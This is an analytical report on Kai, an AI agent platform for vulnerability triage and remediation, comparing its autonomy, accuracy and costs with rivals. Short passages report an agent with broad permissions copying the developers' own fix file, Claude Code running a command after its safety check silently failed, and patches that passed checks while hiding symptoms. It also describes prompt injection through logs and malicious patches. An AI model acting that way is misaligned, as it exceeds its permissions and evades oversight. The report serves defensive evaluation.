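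The buyer should test the scanner as well as Kai. Two popular free scanners, OSV-Scanner and Trivy, reported only 77% and 59% of the real cases in Shi and colleagues' collection, partly because they could not analyse every project. If a scanner reports 77% of the real weaknesses and Kai keeps 98% of those, the buyer will learn of about 75.5%. Perfect triage by Kai would add less than two percentage points, while a better scanner could add more than 20.

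## Letting software make the fix

Once Kai has classified a weakness as real, a person or software has to change a machine to fix it. A mistake here can do more harm than one in triage, because a bad change can stop a working system within seconds.

### What happens to a confirmed weakness

Kai writes fixes for weaknesses in a customer's own applications and hands them to an engineer. Anthropic describes these fixes as "commit-ready", meaning the engineer only has to approve the change and add it to the company's code. They are also supposed to be "least-invasive", meaning they remove the weakness while affecting the rest of the software as little as possible. If version 4.2.1 of the image component is vulnerable and versions 4.2.2 and 5.0 are both safe, Kai would presumably choose 4.2.2, because a major new version is more likely to have removed something the shipping application uses.

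Kai also checks dependencies in both directions. The image component may need newer versions of other components, and other software, such as the label-printing code in the earlier example, may depend on the image component. A program can easily detect that the label code calls a function that no longer exists. If the function still exists but now gives a slightly different result, the problem is much harder to detect and usually takes a test that prints a label. Dependency analysis alone therefore can't guarantee that a fix doesn't break anything, although Anthropic says Kai's analysis ensures this.

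In July 2026, Kai released a feature called Auto Remediation. According to SecurityInfoWatch, it determines whether software can fix each confirmed finding or a person has to. If a person has to, Kai writes a plan and stages the change for the technical team to apply. A buyer should ask how Kai makes this decision and whether customers can set stricter limits.

A prospective customer should ask what "auto-remediation" covers. Anthropic says Kai auto-remediated the true findings among 2.5 million findings from container images, but Bolzoni says engineers receive commit-ready fixes for application findings. If the container findings were handled the same way, Kai prepared the fixes and people still had to install them.

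During an attack, Kai's agents can act more directly by isolating affected machines, revoking login credentials or starting extra monitoring, SiliconANGLE reported. The first two are forms of containment, which limits the damage without removing the weakness. Extra monitoring carries little risk, and isolating a laptop interrupts one employee's work. But some credentials belong to programs, and revoking one of those could stop every system that uses it.

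### How much the software may do alone

Software can recommend a change for a person to make, prepare the change and make it once someone approves, or make it without approval and report it afterwards. A customer can use all three options at once, for example by letting Kai isolate laptops on its own, update servers after approval and only make recommendations about factory equipment.

Human approval offers less protection than it seems to. Somebody who approves 200 changes a day will probably read few of them closely. In the Microsoft trial described earlier, analysts who saw a wrong verdict from an AI agent missed far more malicious emails than analysts who worked without the agent. A company is more likely to get a careful review if it asks for approval only on high-risk changes.

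Government advice is similar. On May 1, 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends giving an agent little autonomy at first and adding more as it proves reliable. It suggests requiring several agents to agree on an action with moderate stakes, and also requiring a person's approval when the stakes are high.

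The agencies also advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out much of what Kai sells, since a list of a company's open weaknesses is very sensitive and many of the affected servers are important. But in separate advice for security teams, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that AI can significantly enhance cybersecurity, while warning that excessive access, untrusted inputs and automated actions without safeguards can open new routes for attackers. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the directorate wants autonomy to increase only as confidence and assurance do. A customer that followed this advice would probably start by using Kai for recommendations.

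### When acting alone is worth the risk

A simple rule can help decide which actions need approval. Software should act without asking when

*expected harm of waiting > probability that the action is wrong × cost of a wrong action.*

Suppose an agent detects signs of an intruder, there is a 20% chance that the alert is false, and an analyst would need 30 minutes to check it. The table applies the rule to a laptop, a controller in a chemical plant, and a supplier's remote connection to the plant. All the numbers are invented.

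| | Isolate the laptop | Isolate the controller | Block the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting on a false alert | $200 | $2 million | $5,000 |
| Expected cost of a wrong action (20% of that) | $40 | $400,000 | $1,000 |
| Damage if a real intruder succeeds | $100,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance that a real intruder succeeds within 30 minutes | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Expected harm of waiting | $40,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
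| Better choice | Act alone | Ask first | Act alone |

With an 80% chance that the intruder is real, the expected harm of waiting to isolate the laptop is 0.8 × 0.5 × $100,000, or $40,000, which is a thousand times the expected cost of a wrong action. Isolating the laptop would be worthwhile even if 99 alerts in 100 were false. The 50% is a guess, but a reasonable one, because criminal intruders take about half an hour on average to move to a second machine.

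For the controller, the rule would favour letting the software act alone if the chance of a false alert were below about 9%. Customers therefore need a measured error rate for each kind of action, which Kai has not published.

The rule also assumes that the analyst would make the right decision and that a correct action has no downside. Both assumptions are roughly true for a laptop, but the second is badly wrong for an industrial plant.

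### Why industrial equipment changes the answer

Isolating a controller can stop production whether or not the intruder is real. If operators have half an hour, they might first bring the process to a safe state or switch to manual control. Waiting for a person's approval can therefore make isolation much less disruptive, even when it is the right decision. An agent that cuts the connection in the middle of a chemical reaction gives operators no time to prepare. The rule leaves out this benefit of waiting, so it makes letting the agent act alone look better than it is.

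Injuries are also hard to put into such a calculation. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries concluded in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments, because the models may invent information and are not reliable enough. The agencies also advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved, since problems can escalate before operators notice them.

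Automatic patching is less useful in a plant. If the plant installs updates during a yearly maintenance stop and the next stop is five months away, an engineer can take three weeks to approve an update without delaying it. Waiting for approval then does no harm, so even a small risk of a wrong action makes it better to ask first. Kai can still save work by preparing and testing the update in time for the stop.

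Software's speed is more useful at the boundary between the plant and other networks. Blocking the supplier's connection shown in the table protects the controller from an outside intruder without changing the controller itself, and a mistaken block does little harm if the plant can run safely without that connection. Engineers who know the plant would have to decide in advance which connections are safe to block.

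SiliconANGLE reported that Kai presents its platform as ideal for companies with industrial networks as well as office and cloud systems. CISA and its partners prefer a design in which plants send data out to AI systems without giving those systems permanent access to the plant's network. Kai could then analyse the plant's weaknesses and recommend changes, but could not reach a controller to make them, which is a much narrower role than the autonomous one it advertises. The agencies also want operators to test AI on non-production equipment first, keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and practise the skills needed to do so.

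### How often automatic repairs are correct

DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised the AI Cyber Challenge, the largest public test of automatic repair. In the final, in August 2025, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced patches for 11. DARPA later said that patching a flaw took 45 minutes on average.

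Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 63 planted flaws in the scored projects, so the teams patched 68% of them. DARPA has also given the total as 70, which would make it 61%. A flaw counted as patched if any of the seven teams fixed it, so one system alone would probably have fixed fewer.

About 84% of the patches from the winner, Team Atlanta, were correct, compared with 32% for Theori, which came third, and 23% for Fuzzing Brain. The two low scores came mostly from bursts of bad patches on one or two projects. Installing such a burst would harm a company far more than it harmed a team's score, because the scoring was lenient. A team lost only about 6% of its points for a project if half its submissions there were wrong.

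To see how far automatic checks can be trusted, Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 flaws to two simpler agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One was Claude Code, whose patches for 53 of the flaws passed every automatic check, meaning that the program still worked in tests and the known attack failed. Two reviewers then read those patches and found that the ones for 20 of the 53 flaws, or 38%, were wrong. For the other agent, the share was 46%.

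Some of the patches hid the symptom. For example, an agent would stop an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions, without correcting what made the program loop. Others closed one route to the flaw and left another open, or changed the program in ways that no test covered. One patch to an image program produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Any system that aims for the least invasive fix risks leaving the underlying mistake in place, because the smallest change that stops an attack sometimes doesn't correct it.

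The AI models for this experiment cost about $340, while checking the patches by hand took two weeks of a person's time. Writing a patch is now cheap, so the main expense in automatic repair is checking whether the patch is right.

Later research suggests that newer models are better at this but still make many mistakes. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, tested agents on 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects. They ran the known attack on each patched program ten times, then the project's existing tests, and then the tests the original developers wrote for their own fix. The agent using Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the attack in 101 cases, but only 68 of its patches passed the developers' tests.

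A bug in the programming language PHP shows how this can happen. A function that creates lists of numbers crashed when it received certain mixtures of data. An agent can stop the crash by making the function reject all mixtures, and the existing tests will pass. But PHP is supposed to accept some mixtures, such as a number and a digit stored as text, and programs that rely on this would stop working. Additional tests from the developers check that PHP still accepts them. A patch that fails those tests isn't always unsafe, because another design could also be reasonable, but it makes the software behave differently from what its makers intended.

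The gap between stopping the attack and passing the developers' tests is closing slowly. Claude Sonnet 4.0, an older model, stopped the attack in 78% of cases and passed the tests in 44%. Opus 4.7 stopped it in 90% and passed the tests in 61%. Anthropic has since released better models, which would probably narrow the gap further.

*Vul4Py* (2026) found a different pattern using 100 flaws in Python programs, each with a working attack and tests of normal behaviour. The best agent, OpenHands, produced passing patches for only 43 flaws, but reviewers confirmed that 41 of those patches were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 without an agent's tools produced five passing patches, because it had to write each one in a single attempt and couldn't run the program to see what failed. These results suggest that good tests can make automatic repair much more trustworthy, although the flaws were different from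 those in the other studies.

Most of these agents had a harder job than Kai often has. When a flaw is in a third-party component, the maker has often already released a safe version, and Kai only has to choose it and handle any side effects. This may help less than it seems, because an update can also change behaviour that no test covers. Anthropic gives no figure for how often Kai's fixes work or how often engineers reject them, but a customer could easily count both during a trial.

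### When a bad change spreads

The best-known example of a bad change spreading at machine speed is CrowdStrike's update of July 19, 2024, which did not involve an AI agent. The company sent a faulty update to its security software on Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

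An agent that repairs 10,000 machines with one decision creates the same kind of risk. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of being faulty, and repairing the damage would cost $500 per machine. Installing it on all 10,000 machines at once has an expected cost of 1% of $5 million, or $50,000.

The usual safeguard is a staged rollout, in which the company updates a small group of machines first and waits to see what happens. If a first group of 100 machines reveals nine out of ten faulty updates, a fault will cost $50,000 nine times out of ten and $5 million otherwise. With a 1% chance that an update is faulty, the expected cost falls to about $5,450 (0.01 × (0.9 × $50,000 + 0.1 × $5 million)), but the other 9,900 machines stay vulnerable a little longer. The first group has to include machines that do each important job, since a hundred computers that never print labels won't reveal an update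 that breaks label printing.

Companies also need a way to undo a change. A firewall rule is easy to reverse, but an update that has converted a database to a new format is harder. In the CrowdStrike case, many of the crashed computers could not start properly, so they could not receive the corrected file, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Before an agent makes a change, companies should therefore know how someone could reverse it if the machine stopped responding.

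### When an agent obeys an attacker

Kai's agents read text that outsiders can influence. For example, a web server's log records what visitors send to it, so an attacker could send a sentence telling any AI that reads the log to treat the server as harmless. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives both instructions and data as text and can mistake one for the other. An agent that only makes recommendations would then give bad advice, but one that acts without human approval could open a firewall.

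The joint guidance on agents includes an example close to Kai's business. A company gives an agent broad access so that it can install security patches. A malicious employee who can't delete the firewall logs directly asks the agent to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs and nothing checks whether the employee is allowed to request that.

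Better models may recognise more of these tricks, but a customer should not have to rely on that. Ordinary code between the model and the machines can reject any action that isn't on a short approved list, whatever the model writes. The agencies also recommend checking permission each time an agent acts, and separating agents that read outside data from agents that make changes. Such limits would fit naturally in Kai's rule-following harness, but Anthropic mentions the harness only in connection with preparing data.

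An attacker can also tamper with the repair. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which hostile text led programming agents to write patches that passed functional tests but contained a new vulnerability. More tests of normal behaviour would not have caught these vulnerabilities, so a company should scan each patch as it would scan code from an untrusted source.

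Even an agent that works correctly can be useful to an attacker. An attacker who knew which signs make it isolate a machine could fake them on hundreds of machines and cause the agent to shut the company down. Limiting how many machines the agent may isolate in an hour without approval would reduce this danger, but would also slow the response to a real attack on that scale.

### The Binance theft and excessive access

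In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with help from one of its own AI tools. *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto* (Betz, 2026) and *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reported Binance's account of the attack.

In September, the hackers invited a Binance engineer to a fake job interview and persuaded him to download an assignment onto his work computer. The assignment contained malicious code that his security software did not detect. On October 20, they used his computer to reach an internal AI tool, which they used to compromise two colleagues' computers. One of those computers contained a credential for installing software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, the hackers used the credential to install their own program, and within about four minutes Binance's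 wallets had sent them the money.

The AI tool was only one step in the attack, and the hackers might have reached the other computers without it. But it gave anyone who controlled one engineer's machine a route to two more. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. Kai's platform would be an even more attractive target, because it needs connections throughout a company and holds a list of the company's weaknesses. A customer should give it separate, short-lived credentials for each kind of action and not let it change the most valuable systems.

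In June, the hackers had already infected the computer of the engineer who held the credential. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials, which is roughly what Kai's agents would do automatically. By then the hackers had learned what he and his colleagues did, and they came back through somebody else. Faster containment would not have taken away that knowledge, but it might have helped more in October, when the hackers spent nine days inside before stealing anything.

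Researchers can make the same mistake with permissions. In an early version of their experiment, Le and colleagues gave the agent full access to its test machine, and it found the file containing the developers' own fix and copied it. The agent was only searching for useful information, so narrow permissions matter even when nobody is attacking.

If something goes wrong, investigators need a record of what the agent read, decided and changed. The agencies advise logging agents' actions under their own identity, so that nobody confuses them with a person's, and preventing agents from altering the logs. Logs are more useful for reconstructing an attack than for stopping one, because a complete record can be so long that people struggle to find the important parts, and an attacker who controls a trusted agent leaves entries that look legitimate.

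Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. Le and colleagues found that Claude Code asked a second model to check the safety of each command, but their setup kept the request from getting through. Claude Code waited about two minutes, then ran the command anyway. The agencies instead recommend that an agent stop and ask a person by default when it is unsure. Before relying on any of Kai's safeguards, a customer could switch each one off in a test and see whether the agent stops.

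### What security chiefs say they allow

Wakefield Research questioned 500 CISOs between June 15 and June 29 for the survey that Kai published in July 2026. All of them worked in four markets, at private-sector companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The table combines results from SecurityInfoWatch and Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*.

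| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Readiness for AI-driven attacks | 89% prepared, including 28% very prepared |
| Who has the advantage | 63% say attackers, 18% say defenders |
| Handling of vulnerabilities | 65% at least half manual, 6% primarily machine-led |
| Critical flaws | 60% take more than a week to fix them |
| Known flaws | 48% leave at least a quarter open for more than 30 days |
| Tasks they allow software to do | 55% asset discovery, 49% ranking weaknesses, 32% remediation |
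| Obstacles to more automation | 52% distrust of automated decisions, 43% governance and compliance, 38% skills, 21% budget |
| What would increase confidence | 52% say being able to audit and explain decisions |
| Mostly or primarily machine-led | 35% now, 45% expected in 12 to 18 months |

More than three-quarters also said that handling vulnerabilities contributes to burnout in their teams.

Kai has an interest in these results, since it released Auto Remediation at about the same time and sells to companies of this size. The 45% forecast is especially convenient for Kai, and people often overestimate how quickly their organisations will change. The finding that half of CISOs don't trust automated decisions is more believable, because it is awkward for a company that sells automation.

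Campus Technology says that 32% of the organisations allow remediation "without human approval", whereas SecurityInfoWatch says only that they permit automated remediation. SecurityInfoWatch's wording could include a program that installs browser updates every night, which companies have used for many years. Neither description means that a third of large companies let AI agents change their servers.

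Verizon's breach study, which is independent of Kai, found that the median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days. In Kai's survey, 60% of CISOs reported taking more than a week to fix critical flaws. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Verizon's covers more kinds of flaw and counts a fix as complete only when it has reached every machine. But Verizon's figure suggests that Kai's survey did not exaggerate the delay, and that some CISOs may think their companies are faster than they are.

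## Rivals, and the AI companies that supply the models

Kai depends on its customers' scanners, which mostly come from older security vendors, and on language models from Anthropic. Both the scanner vendors and the AI companies now offer agents that do some of Kai's work, so Kai competes with its suppliers as well as with other start-ups.

### Vendors that own the scanners

Tenable and Qualys have sold vulnerability scanners for more than 20 years, and their main advantage is the data those scanners collect. Tenable (2026) says it has sensors in more than 40,000 customer environments, covering office, cloud and industrial systems. Two weeks after Kai's launch, Tenable introduced Hexa AI, a set of agents that use this data. The agents can label machines, set up scans, build reports and isolate a risky machine, and customers choose which steps need a person's approval.

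Hexa AI was open only to selected customers at that point. One of them, a French manufacturer, said automatic labelling saved two days of work a month. That is much easier to believe than the 3 million hours a year in Anthropic's case study on Kai, though it is a far smaller saving.

Qualys announced its agents in August 2025, seven months before Kai came out of stealth. Ektare's *From Exposure Whack-a-Mole to Autonomous Cyber Risk Management* describes one that handles Microsoft's monthly security updates. It picks the patches and, where a patch might cause downtime, applies a temporary protection instead. Another agent, as described, covers the whole cycle that Kai sells. It finds weaknesses, ranks them and carries out the repairs under human supervision.

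In August 2026, Qualys added InstaScan, which compares newly disclosed flaws with a live inventory instead of waiting for the next scan. Kai advertises the same ability. According to Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), Qualys claimed a detection rate of more than 90% in technologies that account for 60% to 70% of large companies' vulnerabilities. That would be a little over 54% to 63% of all their vulnerabilities, so customers still need ordinary scans for the rest.

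Kai differs most clearly from these vendors in having no established scanner business to favour. A company that uses one vendor's scanner on its servers and another's on its containers needs a product that treats both fairly. But Qualys also accepts data from other vendors' tools, and a customer can add agents to an existing Qualys contract more easily than approve a new supplier.

ServiceNow could be a more awkward rival because, at some customers, Kai may be sending its repair tickets to ServiceNow's software. Many large companies use that software to record who owns each machine and to assign repair tickets, which is the last step in Kai's process. By August 2026, ServiceNow was also selling agents for exposure management and automatic repair, along with security functions for industrial equipment, and it planned to release a "Vulnerability Resolution AI Specialist" in December.

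### Start-ups with their own agents

7AI's agents respond to alerts and can go on to make repairs that the customer authorises. On the drug manufacturer's shipping server, they would start work when it began running strange commands, whereas Kai would ideally have fixed the weakness weeks earlier. The two companies compete most directly in detection and response, the part of Kai's platform with the least public evidence.

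ArmorCode, founded in 2020, is closer to Kai. It collects findings from other companies' tools, links them to machines and owners, and tracks the repairs. SiliconANGLE's *ArmorCode targets runaway AI costs with four new remediation agents* (2026) reports that the company processes more than 300 billion findings a year. At that rate, it would take about seven hours to process 250 million findings, the number Kai triaged in 20 hours. The comparison favors ArmorCode, because "processing" may mean little more than importing and merging records, but Kai's volume is still not exceptional.

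ArmorCode built its data platform first and added agents later. It announced four in May 2026 and four more in August, including one to investigate whether a flaw is exploitable on a customer's systems and one to schedule patches. It gave no release date for the August group. Kai designed its pipeline around agents from the start. But ArmorCode's agents also share one set of data, so Bolzoni's criticism of companies that add AI to disconnected tools applies to ArmorCode less than it might seem.

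Corma trains its own defensive models, which look for intruders in data from firewalls and other security products and recommend how to respond. In a test by the company, general-purpose models installed a malicious file on a simulated network in 85% of attempts, but found only 12% of the files they had installed. *Corma raises $125M to train cybersecurity-optimized foundation models* (Deutscher, 2026) also reports Corma's claim that its model beat Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on a set of defensive tasks.

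Corma's results cast more doubt on Kai's plans for detecting intruders than on its work on vulnerabilities. The test involved searching a network for a hidden file, which is quite different from deciding whether an application uses a flawed component. In Shi and colleagues' study of that second task, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 88% of the real cases. Corma also ran its test itself, which weakens it as evidence that Kai was wrong to build on general models.

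### One platform or several specialists

A single platform can keep everything its agents learn in one place. Suppose Kai's agents have found an unpatched flaw in the shipping server's image component, and the server then starts running commands just after a customer uploads a picture. An agent with both facts can recognise the attack immediately. If the facts are in two products, an analyst has to connect them. ArmorCode points out that a company using separate agents may also pay several times to investigate the same problem.

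However, passing work between products is getting easier. Tenable, Anthropic and the security company Tanium all support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to use other software. Tenable has also opened a free exchange with more than 50 components for building security agents. Customers could soon connect several specialist products instead of buying one platform, but someone would still have to reconcile the products' records, which may identify the same machine differently.

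Specialists can also do a single job more thoroughly. For example, Horizon3.ai's software attacks a customer's applications to prove that their weaknesses are exploitable, whereas Anthropic doesn't say whether Kai's agents attempt attacks. A company that has to do triage, repair, detection and compliance will probably be second best at some of them.

A platform that handles both triage and detection can also make the same mistake in both. If Kai missed 2% of real weaknesses and an independent detection product missed 10% of the attacks on them, only 0.2% would escape both. But if one wrong inventory record hid a server from both Kai's triage and its detection, Kai would also miss attacks on that server. In the worst case, where Kai's detection missed everything its triage missed, the full 2% would escape both.

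Leaving is also harder, because over a few years a platform accumulates thousands of decisions about which findings to ignore, who owns what and which machines nobody may restart. A customer should therefore insist on being able to export those decisions, with the reasons for them, in a format another product can read.

The case for a single platform is strongest for the steps between the scanner's report and the engineer's ticket, because they all need the same facts. It is weaker for detection, where independence is valuable. A cautious buyer could use Kai for exposure management and keep another company's product to detect intruders.

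### The AI companies' own security tools

The companies that make the leading models now offer their own security tools. *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Anthropic's. *Frontier AI Models for Cybersecurity* (Rashik, 2026) covers OpenAI's and Microsoft's as of June 2026. Rashik is a product manager at ArmorCode, which sells software to manage what such tools find. Google DeepMind introduced its tool, CodeMender, in October 2025.

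| Tool | What it does | Who can use it | Overlap with Kai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Security (Anthropic) | Scans code as it changes, ranks flaws, suggests patches and tracks repairs | Enterprise customers (October 2026) | Triage, ranking and repair of a customer's own code |
| Daybreak, built on Codex Security (OpenAI) | Maps likely attacks on the code, tests flaws in isolation and proposes patches | The public, with the strongest cyber model reserved for verified professionals (June 2026) | The same, plus tests of whether a flaw is exploitable |
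| MDASH (Microsoft) | More than 100 agents find flaws, challenge one another's findings and build working attacks | Customers in a preview (June 2026) | Confirming that a flaw is exploitable |
| CodeMender (Google) | Repairs flaws and rewrites risky code | A research project at its introduction | Writing fixes |

The overlap is mostly in software that customers write themselves. Claude Security could find that the shipping application passes customers' pictures to a flawed component and suggest a patch. It would not show which of the company's 10,000 other machines have the component, who looks after them, or when a factory next stops for maintenance.

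But Anthropic is adding features that resemble Kai's, including one of the main things Kai sells, judging a weakness in its context. Since October, Claude Security has ranked findings by how the customer uses the code, marked them as fixed when a patch arrives, and reopened them if the flaw returns. It can also exchange findings with other systems. Nathan Hunstad, director of security at the compliance company Vanta, said Claude Security's findings matched his team's priorities once the team had described its own risk policy.

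Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf*, adds that the new version doesn't come with zero data retention, under which the AI company keeps none of the customer's data. Some large companies would refuse the product for that reason alone, while others will like having one fewer supplier.

Anthropic also gets to use its best models first. In August 2026, it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security and "coming soon" to partners' tools. Even if the gap was short, Kai can't offer an Anthropic model until Anthropic allows it.

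Anthropic's experience also suggests that finding flaws is now easier than checking them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities, and that human capacity remained the bottleneck. This is good for Kai, which sells triage, but also a little awkward, because the maker of Claude still relies on people to confirm what Claude finds, while Kai describes its own use of Claude as fully autonomous. Their tasks differ, though, since Anthropic has to establish that a new flaw exists, while Kai usually has to decide whether a known one matters on a particular machine.

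The software around a model, called a harness, may matter more than having the newest model. Microsoft's MDASH, which combines several models, scored 96.55% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, while Claude Mythos scored 83.1%, so MDASH missed about a fifth as many. After the Black Hat conference in August, Forrester (2026) predicted that companies would compete to build the best harness in the second half of the year. This supports Kai's emphasis on its own harness, but Microsoft's result shows that AI companies can build good ones too.

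The AI companies' patches also need checking. Forrester cites research by 1Password, a password manager company, in which only 26% of patches written by language models removed the flaw without changing the application's intended behavior. An independent supplier could sell testing of such patches. Kai's pipeline includes verification, but Kai also uses Claude, so its checks could miss some of the same problems that Claude missed when writing a patch.

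### When a model becomes unavailable

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers abruptly lost access to two models. On June 12, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered even the company's foreign employees, and that Anthropic could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for everyone.

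The directive did not affect Anthropic's other models, including the Sonnet and Opus models that Kai uses. Two weeks later, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 was back worldwide by July 1, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

Kai probably lost little, but it should worry about the reason for the order. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The demonstration Anthropic saw used that method to find a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. If so, the government could have applied the same reasoning to Opus, leaving Kai a few hours at most to move its agents to another company's model. Using Opus through Amazon Bedrock would probably not have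 protected Kai, because the June order applied to all access by foreign nationals.

Kai might also see more refused requests if it switched to Fable. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the model's safeguards too broad.

In November, Anthropic voluntarily held back new models. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, set out its voluntary safety measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, in a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The training delay leaves the current models available, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining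 to January*.

Kai can therefore keep working as before, but it will have to wait longer for improvements. Kai designed its platform to benefit from advances in frontier models, which Antova has said were speeding up what it could do. A pause at Anthropic slows those improvements, while a rival that uses OpenAI's models can keep improving. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so even a six-week delay could change which supplier is best.

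Attackers who use open-weight models don't have to wait either. If those models trail the leading ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity and their developers keep up their pace, a two-month pause in releasing the leading models would use up about a third of the defenders' lead.

### What the models cost to run

Kai pays for its models by the token, and a simple formula gives the bill:

*cost = price per million tokens × millions of tokens per investigation × investigations left after merging.*

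AI companies change their prices often and usually charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. If the average were $5 per million tokens, the 60 cents that Shi and colleagues paid for an investigation would buy 120,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. One investigation can use that many because an agent typically rereads what it has gathered at every step.

The table applies this to a batch of 250 million findings. For comparison, it also uses 11 cents per million tokens, the price of the smallest model in Fort's test.

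| Investigations left after merging | Cost at 11 cents per million tokens | Cost at $5 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 250 million (no merging) | $3.3 million | $150 million |
| 2.5 million | $33,000 | $1.5 million |
| 25,000 | $330 | $15,000 |

Kai's harness affects costs far more than Anthropic's prices do. Using the cheaper model cuts the bill by a factor of 45, while merging the findings into 25,000 investigations cuts it by a factor of 10,000.

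Even so, $15,000 is a lot if Kai has to pay it repeatedly. Suppose a customer pays Kai $300,000 a year and sends a batch of this size every month. Investigating everything afresh each time would cost $180,000 a year, or 60% of the contract. If Kai kept its earlier verdicts and only 10% of the investigations each month were new, the first year would cost $31,500 ($15,000 for the first month and $1,500 for each of the other 11). Doubling the token price would then raise the cost from 10.5% of the contract to 21%, which would be unwelcome but affordable.

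These savings reduce accuracy. A stored verdict can become wrong when somebody changes the server, and having a second agent check each decision roughly doubles the bill. If Kai charges a fixed fee, it makes more profit when its agents investigate less. Customers should ask how often Kai reopens old verdicts and who pays for the extra work.

Other companies' marketing suggests that buyers already worry about this. ArmorCode presented its August agents as a way to cap what security teams spend, although it didn't describe a spending limit. Its chief marketing officer, Chandra Sekar, said finance leaders are watching the bill rise while security teams face pressure to adopt AI. Sysdig, which protects cloud software, advertises investigations at 88% lower cost. A company that owns its model can still have this problem. Corma, which does, said one of its hardest tasks was securing enough computing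 capacity to meet demand.

### What could protect Kai

Kai's best protection against rivals is probably what it learns about each customer. Once its agents have recorded details such as which server belongs to the logistics team and must not restart during the night shift, a newcomer would need months to gather the same information. This helps Kai keep customers more than win them. Tenable has data from tens of thousands of organisations, and Kai has not said how many customers it has or whether it may use one customer's data to improve its service for another.

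Kai's connections to other products offer less protection from rivals, because ArmorCode has more than 375 and standards such as MCP make new ones easier to build. Kai also needs data from scanners whose makers compete with it. Those makers could charge more for access or restrict it, though their customers would complain.

Sales partners can introduce Kai to companies that would not otherwise consider such a young supplier. But resellers usually carry several competing products, and they can promote another one if it sells better or earns them more.

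Being able to change models would protect Kai against price rises and another sudden withdrawal. Bedrock offers models from several companies, and the tests Kai used to choose Claude could help it compare replacements. But Anthropic's case study does not discuss switching. A different model might respond differently to the same instructions or dismiss more real weaknesses, so Kai would have to measure the miss rate again before relying on it. Kai could prepare by regularly running a sample of its work through a second company's model. It could also keep an open-weight model on its own servers. That model would be less capable, but no supplier could switch it off. A prospective customer could ask to see Kai run for a day without Claude.

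Industrial systems may be Kai's best opportunity to stand out, because Antova and Bolzoni know them well and the AI companies' tools concentrate on source code. Forrester also noticed that critical infrastructure and OT got far less attention than AI at Black Hat. But Tenable's sensors already cover industrial networks and ServiceNow sells agents for them, and Kai has not yet published a result from a plant.
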